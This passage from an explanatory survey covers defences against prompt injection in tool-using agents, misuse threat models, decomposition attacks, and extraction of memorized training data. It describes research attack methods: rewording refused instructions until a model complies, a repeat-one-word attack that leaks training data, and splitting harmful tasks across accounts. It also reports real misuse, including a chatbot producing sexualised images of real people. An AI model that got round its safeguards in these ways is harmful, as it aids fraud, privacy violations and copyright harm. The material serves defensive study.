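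In real use, attacks are much rarer. Suppose one task in a thousand contains an attack, each task produces one request, and 7% of the requests in attacked tasks are malicious. The user would see about 14,000 harmless requests for every malicious one. In the tests, no attack on those tasks succeeded if the user rejected every request showing the attacker's call, but up to 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. The success rate for a tired user is somewhere in between, but the tests included no real users.

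### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

These controls help only if some component checks each call before it runs. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent is allowed to make a particular call with the values it contains.

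An agent with a tool for changing a shop's payout account can therefore enter any correctly formatted account. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this by giving LangChain a prepared malicious request, and its default code carried out the request on a mock shop. This is the confused deputy problem again, because the framework treats the model's output as proof of permission. The audit covers default behaviour, to which developers can add their own checks or human approval, and Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service.

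The risk also depends on the model. When an injection presented the dangerous action as part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Companies that choose a cheap model for routine work may therefore need the check most.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, refuses a call unless the tool and any restricted values, such as account numbers, are on approved lists and any payment is within a limit. Where the policy requires it, a call must also carry a key that guards against repeated payments. None of 48 prepared attacks got through, nor did any of 29 unauthorised calls from a model that revised its attempts after each refusal. All 10 legitimate calls passed. These are small tests by the tool's own developer, but they found a bug, which shows that a monitor needs testing like other software. An earlier version accepted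 "not a number" as a payment amount because the comparison with the limit didn't catch it.

The rules must come from a source the attacker can't influence. In Progent, another defence, a language model writes the rules for a task and revises them as tool results arrive, so injected text can cause the model to loosen them. Attacks on Progent succeeded in 7% to 42% of runs on the content-dependent tasks in *Trident* when every revision was approved. Trident writes its rules before it reads any untrusted text, and takes a payee's account number from the company's own vendor records. A malicious invoice may affect which known vendor gets paid, but it can't supply a new account number.

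Even perfect checks would not prevent harm done through actions the user has permitted. *APEX* (2026) compares each action with a contract derived from the user's request, and reports no successful attacks on five of six benchmarks and a 0.56% attack success rate on the other. It excludes cases where the user's authorisation is too broad. If the user asks for a reply based on an email thread, an attacker who wrote part of the thread can influence what the reply says.

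### How much usefulness is lost?

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes the performance loss from FIDES as modest, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL similarly. *Trident* reports far larger losses. Its tests used AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 tasks, and ReplanInject, a new set of 45 in which the agent nearly always has to read untrusted content to know what to do. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 under attack, with every approval request granted.

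| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

The researchers designed both Trident and ReplanInject, so the comparison probably favours Trident. Even so, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75% of the attacked ReplanInject tasks, compared with 64% for Trident. With GPT-4.1, Trident also cost about eight times as much per run as an undefended agent.

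Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence and completed 87% of the tasks, more than it did with any of the defences. The researchers deliberately avoided the newest models because these resist the known injections. For a company using such a model, the reason to add an outside check is that it may stop attacks that no benchmark includes yet.

Much of the difficulty arises when untrusted content determines what to do next, as the gap between FIDES with and without approvals shows. The software often can't tell whether an action is legitimate, so the user has to decide. In the hardest ReplanInject tasks, the user says only "do what this email says", and the attacker's instruction is one of those in the email. With all approval requests granted, attacks on these tasks succeeded against Trident in 14% to 28% of runs, depending on the model.

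## What must a threat model for misuse contain?

A runtime monitor can stop the email assistant from obeying a stranger, but it has nothing to stop when the user is a fraudster who wants letters that trick companies into paying false invoices, because the fraudster has an account and permission to send email, and every tool call does what the user asked.

Security engineers usually start by separating authorized users from unauthorized ones, but misuse mostly comes from authorized users. When a subscriber uses an AI assistant to commit fraud, the victim is outside the system and has no account through which to complain, while the company that sells the assistant earns a subscription fee from the fraudster.

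Some actors steal access to a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign using only other people's API keys, which are the passwords software uses to log in to a model. The hacker's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners, who were ordinary paying customers.

The same answer can also be used for good or harm. In another of Anthropic's cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how a family of viruses disables the immune response. The plan was to weaken a virus, but the knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's effect on the immune response. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. Its filter let this work through,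 and Anthropic concludes that a filter can't settle such cases by itself, because the text of a technical request doesn't reliably reveal intent.

### From the actor to the harm

A threat model for misuse must trace how the model's help could lead to someone being harmed outside the system. It names an actor and the actor's resources, such as money, skill, time and accomplices. It then identifies the step that limits this actor and estimates the uplift at that step, which is how much more the actor can achieve with the model than with the other means available. Finally, it estimates the chance that the whole plan succeeds and the harm if it does.

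Take an invented gang of three who write to companies in a supplier's name and ask for payment into a new bank account. The monthly loss to their victims is roughly

H = L × min(n × p, a),

where n is the number of companies they can correspond with, p is the share that pay, a is the number of payments the gang can receive before banks close its accounts, and L is the average loss. The three work 480 hours a month between them. Without AI, each correspondence takes an hour and 1% succeed. They can receive 12 payments a month, and the average loss is £10,000.

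Suppose the gang can run a free open-weight model on its own computer, which halves the time per correspondence. Suppose too that a leading model hosted by a developer cuts that time to 15 minutes and raises the success rate to 1.25%.

| What the gang uses | Companies contacted | Companies that agree to pay | Monthly loss | Monthly loss if banks cut the limit to 6 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
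| No model | 480 | 4.8 | £48,000 | £48,000 |
| Open-weight model | 960 | 9.6 | £96,000 | £60,000 |
| Leading hosted model | 1,920 | 24 | £120,000 | £60,000 |

With the hosted model, five times as many companies agree to pay, but losses rise only by a factor of 2.5. Labour used to limit how much the gang could take, but now it runs out of bank accounts to receive the money.

The hosted model's uplift is £72,000 a month compared with the gang's own labour alone and £24,000 compared with the open-weight model. Its developer could prevent only the £24,000 by refusing every request, since the gang would switch to the open-weight model. In this example, closing accounts faster prevents more loss than perfect refusals would. But if the gang could rent as many accounts as it liked, losses would be £240,000 with the hosted model and £96,000 with the open-weight one, so perfect refusals would prevent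 £144,000.

Other plans are a sequence of steps that must all work. If the steps have success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, given that the earlier ones worked, the plan succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

Suppose three steps each have a 90% chance of success and the fourth has a 1% chance, so P, the chance that all four succeed, is about 0.7%. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises P to only about 0.8%, while one that raises the hard step to 10% raises P tenfold, to about 7%. An impressive answer about an easy step is therefore weak evidence of danger.

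A single error can ruin a long technical procedure, and graders often miss it. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had a model insert realistic mistakes into good technical answers. A common scoring method, which counts expected keywords, lowered the score for only 10.5% of the mistakes. Their own method, which compares answers step by step, did so for 50.9%. Since even the better method missed about half the mistakes, a high score on such a test can't be read directly as a probability of success.

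### Asking, jailbreaking and removing safeguards

The simplest way to get harmful help from an AI system is to ask for it. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much help a criminal can get this way. The researchers, who work at AISI, consulted police and policy experts and wrote fixed conversations about romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each conversation covered six stages of the crime, from planning to reaching more victims. One version stated the criminal purpose openly, and another gave a legitimate-sounding reason for requesting the same information.

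A language model graded the answers of 14 models on two six-point scales, one for how ready the material was to use and one for how far the information went beyond a basic web search. Of 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for readiness, which means a refusal or generic advice, and 67.5% scored 1 or 2 for information. In 5.6%, the material was rated ready to use or better. The legitimate-sounding version raised the readiness score by an average of 0.86 points and the information score by 1.20. The supposed criminal's technical skill made little difference to the answers.

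Simple jailbreaks in the system prompt had no detectable effect. This is little evidence about skilled attackers, since AISI's own experts had broken every system they tested by the end of 2025, sometimes after many hours. A threat model should assume that jailbreaking takes time and expertise, and that some actors have enough of both.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave relatively minimal uplift without extensive effort to get around their safeguards. This conclusion is reasonable as a claim about information, but the comparison is weak because experts estimated what a search engine would have found, and no control group tried the same tasks with one. The study also covered only text, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

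More importantly, the invented gang already knows how to commit fraud but lacks time. A model that writes a fluent reply to a supplier's customer saves the gang an hour without giving it new information, so a test of what information the model provides can miss most of this uplift.

People who have a model's weights can avoid its safeguards by training the refusals away, or by downloading a copy from someone who has already done so. Mai and colleagues tested two such models on requests for fraud advice, and 22.5% of these models' answers were ready to use or better. One was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When the request sounded legitimate, its predicted readiness score was 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Anthropic's much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5, so whether a model complied mattered more for fraud advice than how capable it was.

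The result was the opposite for harder tasks. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave another version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company's computer systems, such as falsifying audit records. It refused none of them but failed to complete any. The argument that open models exist anyway is therefore good for scam letters but poor for tasks that only the best models can do, so an analyst has to ask whether freely available models can perform the particular step that limits the actor.

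Actors can also use a safeguarded model to improve an open one. Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned open models on a leading model's harmless answers and then tested them on dangerous tasks in a related scientific field. They measured the share of the performance gap that this recovered:

(F − W) / (S − W),

where W is the open model's original score, F is its score after fine-tuning, and S is the score of the leading model without safeguards. The main result was about 39%. If the open model scored 2 and the leading one 7, for example, fine-tuning would bring the open model to about 4.

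The gain grew with the amount of training data and with the ability of the leading model. No single answer was dangerous, so a filter that looks for dangerous answers had nothing to block. Training on harmful answers worked even better, so the safeguards did withhold something. The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and covered only eight tasks, so the 39% figure is not a reliable estimate for current models or other subjects.

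### Splitting a task into innocent-looking parts

An actor can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and then combine the results, which researchers call decomposition. In the same simulated company, Kothamasu and colleagues gave seven agents each task whole and then as a series of separate requests, clearing the conversation between requests. Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. They completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, compared with 42.7% to 68.3% of the divided ones. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in operating the software.

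GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the divided tasks than smaller models from the same companies. The researchers attribute this to overthinking, so it isn't evidence of better safeguards.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested the non-refusing small model only on whole tasks, not on the individual parts. If it could also manage the parts, an attacker wouldn't need a leading model for them, and splitting the task would add little uplift.

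Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. For each of 600 harmful goals, the same model wrote five neutral questions and later combined the answers. They changed only the model that answered the questions. A panel of language models then compared the combined answers in pairs. Within both the Qwen and Gemma families, the panel judged them more useful for the harmful goal when a larger model had answered the questions. These comparisons don't show whether any of the results would have worked.

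OpenAI's GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, but still did well in the comparisons. A partial refusal can still include enough information for someone who needs only part of the answer. DeepSeek's model more often refused outright, and its combined answers were less useful.

Liao and colleagues also prove a bound. Let R be the chance that a model's answers to k questions combine into a forbidden result, and R* the same chance for a perfect imitator of the training data. If Δ measures how far the model falls short of that imitator on a complete answer, then

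|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

As models improve, Δ shrinks and R has to approach R*. If the training data contains the pieces of something dangerous, better models will tend to supply them. But the bound is too loose to tightly constrain real models, so the evidence for the effect comes mainly from the experiments. With five questions, the bound permits any difference between R and R* once Δ reaches 0.4, which is only 0.001 per token for a 400-token answer.

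A service could stop decomposition attacks if it knew which requests came from the same person, because it could refuse the last part the attacker needs. An attacker can prevent this by spreading the parts over accounts that the service can't connect. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that better protection then means more false blocks.

Suppose a harmful program needs three functions that ordinary programmers also ask for, and three new accounts each request one of them. The accounts might belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the functions. The service receives identical requests in both cases, so any rule it follows has to treat them alike. Understanding the text better doesn't help, because the cases differ in what happens to the answers afterwards.

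For an attacker who follows a fixed plan and doesn't retry, the lowest attack success rate that a defence can guarantee across all tasks is

max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the average number of innocent requests the defender is willing to block, and D is the number the defender would have to block to stop every attack. The defender saves effort by blocking only one necessary part of each task, preferably the part that the fewest innocent people request.

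Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks with 365 parts and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of the innocent requests, or 17.5%. A service that will block only 1% of them, or about 114, can lower the attack success rate only to about 94%. These limits apply even to an ideal defender who knows exactly which function each request would supply.

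Sun and colleagues tested ten defences. None both stopped the attacks and stayed within limits of 1% for these innocent requests and 0.5% for unrelated ones. On types of task the defences had not seen before, attacks succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

The result depends on innocent requests also arriving through unfamiliar accounts. If ordinary programmers use long-standing accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the service can block new accounts without stopping many innocent requests, at least until the attacker retries and learns what gets through. The false blocks may also be a small share of all traffic. If one request in a thousand overlaps with a dangerous task, blocking 17.5% of those affects about one request in 5,700. Most users would never notice, but those who did would include many of the security engineers whose work protects everyone else.

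Liao and colleagues propose searching past sessions for requests that serve the same hidden goal. This can find related requests but can't show whether one person will receive all the answers. Sun and colleagues point to evidence or controls from outside the text for that, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

### What people have done with the models

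Anthropic's report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The hacker with the stolen keys tracked 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14 of them. The same person also built a search service that exposed the names of people linked to a political movement. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild any that was detected.

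Anthropic says none of these operations depended on an entirely novel technique. This is a little too strong, since the same report describes the lone hacker exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Still, most of the uplift seems to have been extra labour, as with the invented gang. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results.

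Fraud shows the same pattern on a larger scale. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps with 4,700 invented personas. Claude conducted most of the personas' conversations. In two weeks, the personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and its software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation revealed the business behind it. The studio still hired real people for video calls, which the AI personas could not do.

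Influence operations often produced a great deal of text but reached few people, and the limiting step was usually finding an audience. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising company. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with little sign of a real audience. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic had much wider reach because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that posts from one AI-written batch received between almost no views and tens of thousands, probably depending on which account posted them.

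OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American personas. Much of the help they asked ChatGPT for was clerical, such as extracting usernames and formatting them for spreadsheets, and a filter could not reasonably block such requests.

Making sexual images of real people is a different kind of misuse. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make the people in them appear nearly undressed. Grok often produced the images and posted them publicly. X first restricted the feature to paying users and later said it would block such edits of real people.

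These users needed no jailbreak because an open request was enough. Software for making such images already existed, so the uplift came from X making the process easier and providing an audience. There were also very few steps between the system's help and the harm. The image itself was the harm, and other people had seen it before anyone outside the company could react. A scam letter, by contrast, does no damage until somebody pays, and a bank may still intervene.

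### What developers' reports cannot show

A developer sees how people use its own model but very little of what happens afterwards. For example, OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Those figures come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI could not verify them, and the scammers may have had reasons to exaggerate them to their bosses.

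Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic calls its examples notable and novel rather than typical, and no developer can count the misuse it failed to detect. The companies sell the models, so they want to show that they police them well. That doesn't make the cases false, but readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

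The risk score from Guru and colleagues adds up points for the actor, the model's contribution and the impact, so it can be high even if the actor has no known victim. This makes it useful for an early warning. But an attack succeeds only if every step works, so its chance of success comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. They say their score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

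Above all, the reports have no comparison group. Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm caused with AI and looks for it in an operation's speed, scale and depth, but nobody observed the same hackers working without Claude. One of OpenAI's cases suggests that malicious users may carry on without a model's help. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

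### Safeguards or society's other defences?

That case supports the view that society should rely mainly on defences outside the model. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite several researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue against judging safety by a single model or its outputs. A fraudulent payment request can be identical to an honest one except for the account number, so the bank is better placed to recognise it than the model that wrote it. Outside defences also work against every model, including those no developer controls any longer.

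Anthropic found that a platform for life scientists was automatically sending biology questions to a more permissive competitor when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. One developer's refusals mainly affect which company gets such an operator's business.

The same report also provides evidence for safeguards. A researcher planning experiments with a dangerous strain of bird flu could use only Anthropic's weaker models, because filters on the stronger ones reliably blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that the help the researcher received was mostly clerical and much less than its best models could have given. This is the developer's own judgement, but it fits Mai and colleagues' finding that a model's safeguards strongly affected how much help it gave.

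Outside defences have weaknesses too. The Russian group's self-repairing malware was meant to make detection by security companies useless. Society may not get a second chance after the first successful attack with a disease that spreads between people.

The choice between outside defences and developer safeguards should therefore depend on the chain of steps that leads to harm. Most of the effort should go to outside defences when good substitutes for the model are free and the harm still depends on a later step that someone else controls, as with invoice fraud. Developers should do more when only the best models help with the limiting step, or when the output is itself the harm. For advanced biology, Anthropic offers the strongest abilities only to users it has verified. It then has to guess less about users' intent because it has evidence of who they are, but users give up some privacy,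 and the policy may exclude legitimate researchers who don't belong to a well-known institution.

The US government has drafted guidance for the developers' share of the work. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers general-purpose models whose misuse could threaten public safety or national security. According to NIST, it sets out voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and reducing these risks throughout a model's life, and the second draft added an appendix on ways of evaluating models.

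NIST published that draft in January 2025 and appears not to have issued a later version. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still lists the draft's status as "processing consultation". Developers can use the draft as a checklist, but it isn't binding.

The company behind the email assistant can more simply limit how many strangers a new account may write to each day, and raise the limit as the account builds up an ordinary history. This requires no judgement about intent. An honest bookkeeper would rarely reach the limit, but the invented gang would save much less labour unless it could open new accounts as easily as it writes letters.

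## What private or protected data can be extracted from a model?

The email assistant could give a user a stranger's phone number from any of three sources: a web page in the model's training data, an email the assistant has just read, or another customer's mailbox on the same company's servers. The number looks the same in each case, but a defence that protects one of these sources usually doesn't protect the others.

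| Where the data is | Examples | Who suffers from a leak | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Contact details from a web page, the text of a novel | The people described and the copyright owners, who may never have used the system | Permission to send prompts, though access to token probabilities or weights makes the attack easier |
| The current context | The system prompt, the user's emails and files | The company, for its system prompt, and the user, for most of the rest | An account, for the system prompt. For the user's files, a way to plant instructions in something the assistant reads |
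| Records of other users | Other customers' mailboxes and saved notes | Those customers and the people who write to them | A flaw in the software that fetches records, or an assistant with wider access than the person using it |

Ordinary access control can protect other users' records, because a model can't reveal a record that the software never fetches. The check has to use the permissions of the person making the request. If the assistant uses a single login that can open every mailbox and relies on the model to withhold other people's mail, a customer may be able to read that mail just by asking persuasively.

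Data can also move between stores. If the company fine-tunes its model on customers' emails, some of the text may end up in the weights, and deleting the mailbox will not remove it from the model. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) warns that a chatbot trained this way might give one user's phone number to another, even without an attack.

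### How a model comes to repeat its training data

Memorization is the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights, and extraction is getting the model to output that data. Researchers usually measure memorization by attempting extraction, but an attempt can fail even when the data is in the weights.

Training makes most of the passages it uses only slightly more probable, but some end up far more probable than similar text. If c is the prompt and y₁ to yₖ are the tokens of a passage, the chance that the model generates the whole passage is

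P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | c, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The chance of generating the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so an attacker would need about 194 samples on average to extract it once. At 0.99 per token, the passage appears in 61% of samples. At 0.5 per token, the attacker would need about 10¹⁵ samples.

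An attacker who wants to be fairly sure of success needs more than the average number. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give the number of attempts n needed for a chance t of at least one success, when each attempt works with probability q:

n ≥ log(1 − t) / log(1 − q).

A 95% chance of getting the first passage requires n = 580 attempts. These figures assume the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If it always picks the most probable token, the first passage comes out on the first attempt, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable. The same weights can therefore leak more or less depending on settings the operator controls.

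Luo and colleagues found that diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, leaked less memorized personal data than models that write from left to right.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Large language models can reproduce passages of their training text, including personal data. Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an OpenAI model, generate many passages, and picked out those to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a second model did. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were exact copies of training text, and one contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. In 2020 many researchers had expected large models to leak very little, because on average the models predicted new text almost as well as their training text, which suggested they had memorized little.

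The researchers chose GPT-2 partly because its training data came from the public web, so the attack exposed no real secrets. They argued that repeating public data can still violate privacy. The person in their example had published contact details for a software project, and a chatbot might repeat them in a completely different setting. The attack recovered whatever memorized text it happened to find, so extracting one particular person's address would be harder.

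Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) investigated why real attacks seemed to recover so little training data in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Testers who prompted a model with the beginning of a training passage could often get the rest, and they estimated that many models had memorized about 1% of their training data in this sense. By contrast, attackers without access to the training data had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's.

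Most of the gap came from the difficulty of checking whether a model's output was in its training data. Nasr and colleagues prompted nine open models with random five-token pieces of Wikipedia, then searched the models' published training data for the output. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length after comparing recent news articles with older training data. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Each model generated a billion tokens, from which they recovered between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences.

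ChatGPT at first appeared to have memorized almost nothing, because training it to behave like a chatbot had hidden the memorized text without removing it. But when researchers asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped and began to produce text that resembled ordinary web pages, some of it copied from its training data. It produced training data 150 times as often as in normal use. For $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 training examples, which Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* says included personal information about dozens of people.

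As far as they knew, the trick worked only on that model, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used two attacks to undo a model's chatbot training in a later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. According to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, one of these attacks was to fine-tune ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, which made it output pieces of *New York Times* articles.

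### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly misspelled and reordered versions of the instruction until one worked. They then repeatedly asked each model to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

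They measured the result by near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. A program finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output, joins runs separated by only a few words, and discards every joined block with fewer than 100 matching words. If m is the number of matching words left and |B| is the length of the book,

nv-recall = m / |B|.

For a hypothetical 80,000-word book, blocks totalling 20,000 matching words would give 25%, while a thousand separate matches of 90 words each would give zero. The measure is deliberately strict, and it also misses passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

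These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | nv-recall | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

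Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs recovered 10% or less, but even Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the models. They tuned the settings separately for each model, usually reported the best run, and mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but they recovered more when they restarted at each chapter and repeated refused requests. Its 4.0% result therefore measures how well its refusals worked against one procedure and indicates little about how much of the book is in its weights.

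The results matter most to copyright owners, although paying $120 for an imperfect copy is a poor way to pirate a novel. By January 2026, judges in two US cases had found that training on books can be fair use, noting that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of models reproducing their work. A German court had ruled that memorized text in a model can be an infringing copy, but the ruling was under appeal.

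The results are weaker evidence about private data. Copies and quotations of a famous novel are all over the web, and models memorize repeated text more readily. A letter that appears once in the training data is probably much harder to extract, though Carlini and colleagues recovered strings that appeared in only one document.

### When does reproduced text prove memorization?

Ahmed and colleagues had good reason to think their matches were not coincidences. The passages were long, and the same procedure failed on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. Other researchers have relied on much weaker evidence.

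*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who worked on the book study, criticises the paper's method. The figure counted any match of five words, such as "two cups on the table". For a book of 300 excerpts, the method would search 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that could give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copied passages of hundreds of words, but people considering lawsuits had begun to ask about the 85–90% figure.

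*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a reproduced passage as evidence of memorization only if the model is more likely to generate it than comparable passages outside its training data. Otherwise the passage may be predictable rather than memorized. In the extreme case, a tester writes "repeat after me" followed by a sentence from the training data. The model repeats it perfectly, but it would repeat a new sentence just as well.

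Their test works as follows. The tester collects N control passages that match the suspected one in source, format and length but that the model can't have seen. The tester scores every passage in the same way, for example by its generation probability, and chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α. The suspected passage has to score strictly higher than the K-th highest control, where

K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋

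and the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 controls and a rate of 1%, K = ⌊0.01 × 100⌋ = 1, so the passage must beat all 99. If the highest control has a probability of 2 in a million, a passage with a probability of 3 in a million passes and one with 1 in a million doesn't.

The test doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores. If the model had never seen the suspected passage, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first by luck 1% of the time. With only 98 controls, K would be 0 and no passage could pass at that rate. The 1% rate applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 5,000 unseen passages should expect about 50 to pass. A passage that fails the test may still be stored in the weights.

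Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with published training data. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. Given the preceding 50 tokens, the model completed the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The corresponding rate for unseen text was 1.84%. The false-positive share was therefore

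1.84 / 7.54 ≈ 24%.

A study that tested only training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorized. The comparison can't show which of those passages the model could have guessed. With 50-token completions, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for unseen ones, and the one supposedly unseen passage behind the second figure turned out to have been in the training data. The overcounting therefore mainly affects very short matches, and correcting for it leaves the book results of Ahmed and colleagues largely intact.

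A model can also memorize text that no attacker could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker making 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of it word for word. Some of the probability thresholds for counting a passage as memorized were around 10⁻²¹, and generating a passage that improbable would take about seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and could realistically be extracted. The 12.3% figure is more useful for a privacy threat model, though the 68.5% might matter to a court deciding whether the weights contain a copy.

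The controls are the weak point of the method. The newer book paired with *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already memorized, so the researchers had to remove the quotations. Sherlock Holmes stories have no matching control, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and there are no new stories by him to compare them with.

### Was this record in the training data?

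Finding text that a model certainly hasn't seen is also the main difficulty in research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can harm the person the record describes even if the attacker recovers no text. If a clinic trains a model on the records of its cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was included learns that person's diagnosis.

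Researchers who study a language model can rarely set examples aside before training, as they would for a classifier, so they assemble the unseen examples afterwards. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training examples and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. A simple classifier that looked only at which words an article contained, with no access to the model, identified 94.7% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones, far better than the best published attack on that benchmark. An attack can therefore score well by detecting the age of an article.

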